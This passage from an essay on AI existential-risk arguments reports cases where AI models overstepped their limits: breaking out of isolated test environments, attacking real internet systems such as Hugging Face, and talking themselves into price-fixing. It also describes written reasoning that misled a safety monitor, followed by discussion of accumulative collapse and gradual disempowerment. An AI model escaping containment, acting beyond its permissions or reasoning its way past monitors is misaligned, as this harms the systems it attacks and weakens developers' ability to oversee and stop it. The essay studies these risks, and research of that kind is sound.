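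Barak predicted that bad tendencies would grow from one generation to the next and cause visible failures, and events so far mostly fit this. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical and then persuaded itself to do it. However, Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of anything so severe, and the company did not discover one January break-in until August.

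Anthropic also misjudged the cause at first. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the cases as closer to operational failures because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Misconfiguration can't explain every incident either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

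In a recreated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. If runs are independent, ten runs at the lower rate have a 97% chance of including at least one such action. Anthropic is unsure how well the test predicts real behaviour, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It found no single root cause, though extra alignment training seems to help. One type of monitor would have missed the original Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

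Anthropic still counts Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 among its production models, much as one would expect from Shah's reply. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and its products have safeguards that the exercises lacked. This decision may be sensible for these models, but it becomes more dangerous if companies repeat it for each new generation while the possible damage grows.

OpenAI's response is better evidence that warnings lead to action. In July several of its AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was concerned by that incident and by early signs that a forthcoming model might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*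 that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety.

OpenAI then improved its monitoring and replayed the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had reached Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in network settings to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes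 a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

This is a case of early correction, and it took about two months. But the changes mainly improved OpenAI's ability to contain and stop its models, and the September model still found a way out. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research and therefore depends heavily on isolation. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which should reveal many weaknesses, though only those that today's models can find. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It treats a complete, evidence-based safety argument as a goal to work towards, partly because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

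Competition could make the next pause harder. OpenAI says it lost ground by stopping and does not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It has proposed common rules so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with safety incidents. But a critic whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the company has also dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risks are acceptable. So far, each company decides for itself when to stop and for how long, which is the weakness Carlsmith expected.

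Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, as @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports. In October, an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that "low" was right for the models of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything from it.

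Part of Anthropic's case does depend on there being no jump. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because of the company's experience with earlier models, and lists a sudden change in capabilities or behaviour as a limitation. Smooth progress makes that experience a better guide, but it still removes the protection that METR considered most important, which is the models' limited capability. Alignment and safeguards have to replace that protection before it is gone, and the time left to do so may be getting shorter. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

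## Kasirzadeh's argument from accumulating harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a route to catastrophe in which familiar harms such as disinformation, hacking, surveillance and unemployment build up until society is too fragile to survive a shock. This route requires neither misaligned AI nor superintelligence, whereas Christiano and Carlsmith worry about AI systems with the wrong aims.

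Researchers have mostly treated these harms as a separate subject from extinction. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology's dangers, said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that enough harms of the kind that concern Gebru could together become existential.

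Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, meaning the possibility that a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that drives humanity extinct or permanently reduces its potential. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maker.

In "accumulative" risk, many AI systems, each affecting only some parts of society, cause a series of smaller disruptions. These gradually weaken society's ability to absorb damage and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think this less plausible than a decisive catastrophe.

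Other writers use "accumulative" more broadly than Kasirzadeh, whose definition requires a collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment, concentrated power and human enfeeblement among accumulative risks, and some of these could permanently deprive people of influence without a collapse.

### How harms could add up

Kasirzadeh's causal model has four stages. It begins with a disturbance, such as a software bug or corrupted data. The disturbance spreads through connections, as when a small trading error triggers a chain of automated responses in a financial market. Feedback then amplifies the disturbance. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

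She applies this model to economic, political and military systems. In the economy, AI replaces routine office work while most of the gains go to people who already have the resources to adapt. In politics, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Military uses of AI change relations between states, and those relations influence what developers build next. Problems in one system also spread to the others.

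Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of harms from AI to climate change, in which minor emissions add up to a large total. The comparison holds only if the damage from AI also persists. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, whereas people can patch software and retrain workers.

Whether harms accumulate therefore depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each disruption does 10 points of damage to a society's institutions, which collapse at 50 points. If people repair half the existing damage before the next disruption, the total never reaches 20 points. If they repair only 8 points each time, the total grows by 2 points with each disruption, and the institutions collapse at the twenty-first.

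Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends both on many harms and on repair being too slow, or slowing as damage mounts. She says repair does slow, because each new disruption is more likely to worsen existing problems than to prompt a correction. Jedlička observes that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes matters worse.

Research on past societies gives mixed support to Kasirzadeh's model. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) studied eight centuries of annual records of building activity and climate in what is now the south-western United States. They found that societies systematically lost resilience before they collapsed, which fits the model.

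But small shocks can make a society stronger. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) examined 154 prehistoric population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They roughly estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. Populations that had more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups, but were also more resilient overall.

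These findings are compatible if shocks strengthen people who have the time and means to learn from them, and weaken people who don't. The most worrying AI harms would then be those that damage this ability to learn, for example by destroying trust in reliable information. Neither study can show whether AI is doing this, and prehistoric villages are only loosely comparable to a modern economy.

### The perfect storm MISTER

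Kasirzadeh illustrates her argument with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its parts. The table separates the steps she supports with evidence or argument from those she only narrates.

| Step | What happens in the story | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI tailors propaganda to each person until rational public debate is nearly impossible | Partly argued: research on recommender systems and realistic fakes shows the means, but not an effect this large |
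| Insecurity | Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories create deadlier pathogens, and people cannot tell real records from fakes | Partly argued: one company's research shows that AI for drug discovery can also help design toxic compounds |
| Surveillance and lost trust | Democracies and dictatorships both monitor people constantly, and people censor themselves | Partly argued: spyware scandals in Greece and Poland, and research on self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe |
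| Economic destabilization | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth, and the world economy splits into American and Chinese blocs | Narrated, including the figures |
| Rights infringement | People lose their privacy and free expression, and AI profiling makes discrimination worse | Mostly follows from the surveillance step |
| Trigger | An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once | Narrated |
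| Collapse | Blackouts lead to market crashes, riots, failing hospitals and wars, and nations cannot coordinate a response | Narrated, with general research on how failures spread through networks |

The evidence for the separate harms is stronger than the evidence that they reinforce each other. The argument depends on how strongly the harms in each pair do so, and five harms make ten pairs. Kasirzadeh describes some of these links but doesn't estimate how strong any of them are. She acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of the feedback and test them against historical data.

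The story also doesn't show how much of the collapse is due to the years of accumulated harm. According to the accumulative hypothesis, a modest shock is enough once society has become fragile, but the trigger in the story is simultaneous blackouts on three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

A power failure is at least a sensible choice of trigger, because almost all infrastructure and industry needs electricity. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 study of how different regions would cope with global disasters, identifies a prolonged blackout as the most likely way to lose infrastructure on a continental or global scale.

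Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled such blackouts, using Venezuela's 2019 power failures as a case study. In their model, a cyberattack on the American grid seriously disrupts the food supply, but people might avoid famine if they shared food equitably. If a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere damaged the grid with an electromagnetic pulse, and recovery took a year, famine could be widespread.

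This result supports Kasirzadeh's argument better than her own scenario does. Sharing food during a blackout requires working institutions and people who trust what officials tell them. A society that had lost both to years of manipulation and surveillance might starve in a blackout that a healthier one would survive. The accumulated harm would then have turned the blackout into a famine, though the model covers one country and doesn't predict the end of civilisation.

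### Removing the jump

Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't need a jump in capability. The AI systems in the MISTER scenario are assistants, trading programs, surveillance tools and household devices. Every step of the scenario can happen if they improve along the existing trend, without any of them becoming generally more capable than people or taking control of anything.

The argument does need a threshold in society. If each harm only made the world a little worse, the world would become poorer and more oppressive, but it wouldn't suddenly collapse. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the threshold lies or how anyone would know it was near, and she leaves the question to later research. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a long period without collapse could mean either that society is coping or that damage is building up unseen.

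The threshold doesn't have to be a sharp line. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate this with a smooth S-shaped curve that relates a risk score to the combined strength of several pressures. As the combined pressure rises from −2 to 2 on an arbitrary scale, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.88. Someone who had watched only the flat part of the curve would have little warning of the steep part. They did not fit the curve to any data, so it shows only that such behaviour is possible.

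Faster progress in AI would still make Kasirzadeh's conclusion more likely. In the example above, people repaired half of the damage between disruptions, which kept the total below 20 points. If disruptions came twice as often and people worked at the same pace, they would repair only about 29% of the damage between disruptions, and the total would climb towards 34. A society with a threshold of 30 would survive the slower sequence but not the faster one.

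### Whether people could rebuild

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing extinction or unrecoverable loss. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

The reply explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would last. COVID-19 reached almost every country, and the world economy recovered from it. Interdependence does make recovery harder in one respect, because a global collapse would leave no intact region to send help. But it would also leave survivors in many places, and only some of them would have to rebuild successfully.

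Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, gives further reasons to expect a modern collapse to be worse. Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* reports his view that past collapses were regional and often left ordinary people better off, as when people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. Today all societies belong to one economic system, and elites fighting to regain power would have nuclear weapons instead of swords. Penguin's description of his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) goes further and predicts that a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible". Nuclear weapons are a good reason to expect more deaths, but they don't by themselves show that a collapse would be irreversible.

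Permanence is central to Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which examines each step from a local failure to an existential outcome and what could stop it. They insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, and recovery need not recreate today's institutions or technology. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent has to explain what would prevent every realistic form of recovery.

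Sienicki and Sienicki identify two mechanisms that could make recovery much harder. People might keep their equipment and expertise but lose the ability to organise them, because communications have failed or nobody accepts anyone's authority. Backups might also fail together because they depend on the same network, supplier or software. MISTER contains both weaknesses. But people can form new institutions, even if it takes generations, so these mechanisms explain a long collapse better than a permanent one.

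Physical damage could last longer. According to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to produce large power transformers, many of which are custom-made. A delay of that length could cause a famine but not a permanent loss.

Jehn (2024) explains that the time a society needs to recover depends on how complex it was, how much it lost and what level it wants to regain. Rebuilding industry from a pre-industrial society is a different task from returning to farming after living as hunter-gatherers. Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario ends in global dysfunction and war, but Kasirzadeh does not say how far civilisation falls.

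The most plausible causes of permanent loss are extreme climate change and the depletion of resources, which AI could worsen but which are not among the harms in the MISTER scenario. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from collapse, thinks extreme climate change is probably the biggest reason recovery might fail. Warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. In the simulations in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), how fast a civilisation uses up its resources was one of the two strongest influences on its resilience in all but one of the scenarios.

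Christiano's version of collapse better explains why a collapse would be permanent, because the AI systems would still be there to keep people from regaining control. After MISTER, nothing would be actively preventing people from rebuilding. If a collapse like MISTER had a 20% chance of happening, the existential risk would be 1% if people had a 95% chance of recovering, and 10% if they had a 50% chance. Kasirzadeh makes a reasonable case that accumulated harm could contribute to a catastrophe, but a much weaker one that the catastrophe would be existential.

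### Different governance for each risk

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, much like the international system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments would monitor the development of advanced AI, impose strict rules on it, and prepare a joint emergency response. They would focus mainly on a few powerful projects and would have to act quickly.

For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She models it on financial regulation, where officials look for dangers to the whole system as well as to single banks. She would combine this network with central oversight of the most advanced AI. She argues that people who work on privacy or discrimination rarely exchange methods with people who work on catastrophes, so both groups could miss a danger that builds up between their fields.

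Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly distinguishes between harm that follows directly from one failure and harm that comes from feedback and interactions. Traditional risk management suits the first kind. For the second, Chin recommends methods that analyse the whole system, because a disaster can happen even when every component works as intended.

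Slow harms may also attract too little attention. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to everyday conversations with AI and argues that people find a single catastrophic event easier to imagine than gradual damage. Its scenario illustrates this damage but is not evidence that it is occurring.

Regulators can't tell how close society is to a threshold that nobody has located, but they could measure how quickly services and public trust recover after small failures. If recovery took longer each time, that would support Kasirzadeh's account. If it got faster, the pattern would look more like the one Riris and colleagues found.

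Governments can also prepare for collapse without knowing where the threshold is. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups, alternative communications, and people who can still run essential services without AI. Such measures can be expensive. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, a 2021 study, estimates that protecting the grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion in the United States and $100 billion worldwide. Protection against cyberattacks, the trigger in MISTER, would cost more. The study therefore also favours backup plans for feeding people if the grid fails anyway.

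## The argument that people lose influence step by step

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse, from which people might recover. Arguments for gradual disempowerment don't require a collapse. In these arguments, companies and governments keep working, perhaps better than ever, but need people less and less. If people eventually can't reverse this, they permanently lose control of their future.

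### Critch's production web

In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told an early version of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. ("Multipolar" means that many actors hold power.) In his scenario, technology companies sell software that advises managers, and the managers soon let it do almost all their work. Companies that refuse to automate fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that can run without any outside company. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

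At first people have little reason to object, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Competition law is no help, since its test is whether companies are harming consumers. Regulators can't follow the payments, and even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen until nobody can survive.

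Critch then varies the story. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, and the strict countries lose business to the lax ones. The ending stays the same because whoever automates next gains a competitive advantage. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting one AI system or one company may not change where the economy ends up.

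He also tells a fast version of the story. Automated trading organisations appear within about a month and do business with almost every major company by day 150. In the second year they build factories that each produce five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a particular speed. But the slow version is harder to accept, because it requires governments to fail for years while people watch, rather than for a few months.

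The AI in Critch's companies is misaligned. The owners want the companies to be productive, but nobody understands the objectives their software learned. Someone could reply that the story would end well if developers learned to make AI do what its owners intend.

### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reject that reply in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of society even if each AI system did what its designers intended. Their argument has six claims.

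1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through actions such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
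4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

People exercise explicit control deliberately, as when voters remove a minister or customers stop buying from a company. Implicit control works even when nobody intends it. A factory owner who cares only about profit still has to pay enough to attract workers, and a dictator still needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit control because every society has had it. Governments have seized property and committed genocide, but all of them depended on people, and those that failed to support basic human needs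 eventually collapsed.

Explicit control has never been complete. In the comments on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, a 2025 post by GideonF, one reader points out that even a large majority of citizens can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off today, because the law protects its owner. Anyone measuring a loss of control has to start from this limited control, so the new part of the argument is mostly about implicit control.

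### The economy

According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages make up about 60% of American GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year), and consumer spending makes up about 70%. These shares overlap because one measures income and the other spending. Companies cater to ordinary people because households buy most of what the economy produces, and households can afford to because employers need their work.

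If automation made the economy ten times larger while the wage share fell from 60% to 6%, workers as a group would earn as much as before, but they would be a minor market. Companies could earn far more by selling chips, electricity and robots to other companies than by selling food and homes to workers. People who own shares would still have money to spend, which is the basis of the main objection to this part of the argument.

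Economists often reply that people can always find work at some wage, because even a worse worker is worth hiring for something. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, accepts this in principle, but told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that employers might still not bother. Few would want to hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it, because supervising them and correcting their mistakes would cost too much. The wage might also be too low to live on. If a machine does an hour of human work for 50 cents, a person competing with it earns at most $4 in an eight-hour day.

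Competition could push even employers who prefer human workers out of the market. Duvenaud expects that once machines are clearly better at surgery, a hospital that uses a human surgeon will seem irresponsible. Displacement may also start before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, that kind of work could spread through the economy while people still have jobs.

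Rising wages would not show that workers are safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart in which wages rise for a while and then collapse. As long as some essential tasks need people, cheap automation of everything else makes those tasks more valuable. Once AI can do those tasks too, workers can no longer sell their labor at a good price.

### Culture

Every song, custom and political idea has so far needed people to create it and pass it on. This gives people some implicit control over culture, since a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says opposed violence and sex, though a crusade also helped destroy them.

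AI could weaken this control by producing culture itself. AI systems that talk mostly to one another could develop norms that take no account of human welfare, and people who spend hours a day talking to AI would absorb some of them. This could happen even if AI were perfectly obedient. Many people regret the time they spend on short videos, and the people who make the videos know it, but any of them who switches to making something more worthwhile loses viewers. If every video maker had an obedient AI assistant, the assistants would help them all compete for the same attention.

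The claim about culture is the least developed part of the argument. It gives a reason to expect culture to change, but little reason to expect the change to be hostile to people. It matters mainly because people have to agree on what is wrong with an economy or a government to correct it, and AI-made culture could make that agreement harder to reach.

### One state, from wage taxes to AI profits

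Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries largely because they needed free and educated people to make their countries rich and militarily strong. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that replacing labour with AI gives societies less incentive to care about people and makes the already powerful harder to dislodge.

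An imaginary democracy shows how citizens could lose leverage without losing any formal rights. The percentages in the table are invented, and the cost of a strike is one month's share of the revenue from people's work and from what they buy with their wages.

| Stage | Revenue from people's work and spending | Revenue lost in a month-long general strike | Leverage citizens still have |
|---|---|---|---|
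| Wages fund the state | 80% | 6.7% | Votes, courts, protests, strikes, emigration, and officials and soldiers who can refuse orders |
| AI profits supply half the revenue | 50% | 4.2% | The same, but strikes and emigration do less damage |
| Most people live on state payments | 10% | 0.8% | Votes, courts, protests, and officials and soldiers who can refuse orders |
| AI also runs the offices, police and army | 10% | 0.8% | Votes and court rulings, if whoever controls the machines respects them |

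When AI profits supply half of a government's revenue, the government also has a reason to please AI companies. These companies can threaten to move abroad, which is a more serious threat than a strike. Citizens still have a lot of power, however, and could use it to write guarantees into the constitution. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that governments should pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

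At the third stage, the state no longer depends on its citizens. Instead, they depend on it for money, and it saves money when one of them emigrates. Duvenaud expects politics to become much more bitter, because campaigning for larger payments would be the only way for most people to get ahead. A government under this constant pressure would have a reason to limit its citizens' influence.

Soldiers and officials matter most at this point, because they can refuse to act against the public. Duvenaud notes that if someone goes on the radio today and claims to be the new president, people can call soldiers they know to check. Once machines do the fighting, whoever can give them orders has control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will hand control to AI anyway, because it is faster and potentially cheaper. The paper suggests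 that countries might do best to insist that their enemies keep people in charge of their weapons, since people can show compassion.

At the last stage people still vote, but their votes count only if whoever controls the machines accepts the result. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared. If a few leaders control the machines, this is power concentration. For all people to lose control, those leaders must also become unable to direct the systems that act in their name. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that this would happen without misaligned AI.

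The evidence for this sequence comes partly from rentier states, which get their income from resources such as oil instead of from their citizens' work. *Position* cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, saying that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. They are better evidence that people can lose political influence, or never gain it, while living comfortably. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes.

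AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. But being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. North Korea depends on its people's labour and treats them terribly. And democracies look after pensioners, who mostly no longer work, though pensioners vote and almost everyone hopes to become one. So Duvenaud's account of history gives one important reason why governments serve their citizens, but probably not the only one.

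### How a loss in one system weakens the others

People often use one system to correct another. If the economy stops providing jobs, voters can demand a tax on automation. But companies that profit from automation can spend some of their new wealth on lobbying and persuading the public. If they succeed, they automate further and have more to spend.

Some remedies for people's loss of influence in one area also make them more dependent on another. If the government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can still buy what they need, but their income now depends entirely on politics. If they lose that payment, they can't look for another provider the way a worker who loses a job can look for another employer.

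In a toy model, people's influence over the economy, culture and the state each starts at 100, the maximum score. Every year, automation removes 6 points from each score, and people regain a tenth of their average score in the other two systems. At full strength they can regain 10 points a year, so the scores stay at 100. If people permanently lose all influence over the economy, their scores for culture and the state each fall by one point in the first year, because they lose 6 points but regain only a tenth of the average of 0 and 100, which is 5. The yearly loss grows as both scores fall. Each score is still about 67 after 20 years, but reaches zero after 37.

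The decline is slow at first and then speeds up, although automation removes the same amount every year. But the result depends on small differences. If people won back an eighth of their average score instead of a tenth, they would regain 6.25 points a year and keep their influence over culture and the state indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the three systems are connected, but nobody has measured how strongly. The argument also assumes, as Jedlička points out, that technical progress continues without interruption, whereas people might notice what was happening and stop it.

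### Why obedient AI might not be enough

In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic argued that people with capable, obedient AI would ask it whether they were about to lose power, and would change course if it said yes. The critic argued that shareholders and politicians would do this out of self-interest, without needing to cooperate.

The authors gave two main answers. First, competition may be hard to escape even for people who understand it, so they could see the harm coming and still go ahead. Second, most AI will belong to companies and governments, so it will serve those institutions, which may serve people less well than they appear to. One author imagines a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want it to promote world peace and others want it to put their own country first, so they give it muddled instructions, which rival factions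 keep trying to rewrite. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone else permanently loses influence.

This example shows that calling an AI "obedient" is incomplete without saying whom it obeys. But if one power structure wins, that looks more like concentration of power than like all of humanity losing control, and the critic thought that at least some people would keep their power. The same author replied that when change is slow, it is hard to tell a selfish power grab from trying to keep up with competitors.

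### From a smaller share to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the world's resources and decisions, though they may be getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, the total amount they have also shrinks, and they may eventually be unable to meet basic needs. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from 100% to 1%, people would have ten times as much as they have today. If the economy then tripled and the human share fell to 0.01%, they would have less than a third of what they have today.

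Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly from the six claims, but absolute disempowerment also requires scarcity. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period in which machines make almost everything cheap, with the danger coming later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. A family living happily on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent" to a society that could use it to run millions of digital minds.

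One participant on LessWrong answered that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of GDP, and would cost an even smaller share of a larger economy. Another replied that living as comfortably as today takes about 100% of today's GDP. That would still be only 1% of an economy a hundred times larger. But people may be unable to pay for what they need even when it is a small share of world output. Suppose a family with an income of $15,000 a year rents land for $200 to grow its food. If a company offers $20,000 for the same land to put computers on it, the family can't match the offer and loses the land. Food prices would rise elsewhere for the same reason.

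Governments could prevent this by reserving land for people. Duvenaud's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that humans and AI would surely have agreed on such a reserve by then, since the rest of the solar system offers far more room. Duvenaud compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the jungle, but if the city grows one household at a time, each household has a reason to take a little more of it. He thinks a good outcome probably requires strong global coordination, and worries that this will come only after people have lost the influence to shape it.

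Extinction therefore requires lasting scarcity, no reliable protection for people, and nobody both willing and able to keep them alive. The step to extinction is the weakest in the argument. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't live off a small share of the machine economy forever.

However, relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe without extinction if it became permanent. GideonF, whose post grew out of work with several of the paper's authors, sketches eight ways this could happen even if developers know how to build AI that always allows people to switch it off. People might depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be disastrous. Companies that ever overrule their AI might lose out to companies that never do. Governments might give AI a legal right not to be shut down, or owners might come to believe that it deserves to rule.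 But GideonF doesn't count people's loss of power as permanent, however long it lasts, if they could get together and switch the systems off.

The 80,000 Hours problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* accepts that people could still flourish without control if benevolent AI ran society for them. It gives more weight to the risk that people would hand over control unintentionally, and that unconscious machines or ruthless competition between digital agents would then shape the future. Someone who thinks self-government is essential will find the argument stronger than someone who cares only about welfare will.

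### Whether the argument assumes a jump

Kulveit and colleagues explicitly drop two parts of the older arguments, a sudden jump in AI capability and AI systems seeking power together. But they keep one very strong assumption, that machines will eventually outcompete people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

This assumption is about how capable AI becomes, not how suddenly. If AI took over 5% of all tasks each year, it would do everything after 20 years without departing from the trend. But people's bargaining power might still fall suddenly. After 19 years, workers who do the last 5% of tasks could still command high wages and stop the economy by going on strike. A year later they could do neither. In a comment on GideonF's post, David Krueger says he sees gradual disempowerment mostly as a continuation of historical trends, whereas his co-author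 Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant.

The argument might also work if people remain better than AI at some jobs, such as nursing or diplomacy, because a government can stop depending on its citizens once AI replaces most of its taxpayers, soldiers and officials. One LessWrong reader, describing what he took to be Kulveit's view, suggested that companies may build AI that excels at whatever earns money but is much worse at difficult social problems. Such AI could displace people without helping them much to keep control.

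A harder problem is that AI able to do almost every job could also do AI research. Long before it replaced the last human worker, it might have started the kind of feedback loop that Davidson models, or become capable of seizing power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz puts "gradual" in quotation marks and describes the process as accompanying a transition from AGI to superintelligence. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people's hold on the state slowly weakens, and then they lose power faster, for example through a coup.

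So the assumption that AI will outcompete people doesn't presuppose a sudden jump in capability, but it does make very fast growth more likely, which is a problem for the argument. Tax systems, armies and cultures take years to change. If AI went from doing half of all jobs to nearly all of them in a few months, governments would have little time to reorganise around AI profits, and something more abrupt might happen first. One co-author conceded on LessWrong that evidence of faster change would be a good objection to the scenario, which mainly describes a sustained period of technological unemployment. For gradual disempowerment to be enough on its own, AI must therefore become extremely capable, but slowly enough for society to adapt to it.

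## Whether owners of capital would stay in control

Employers may stop needing people's work, but people would still own the machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power.

### Davidson's objection

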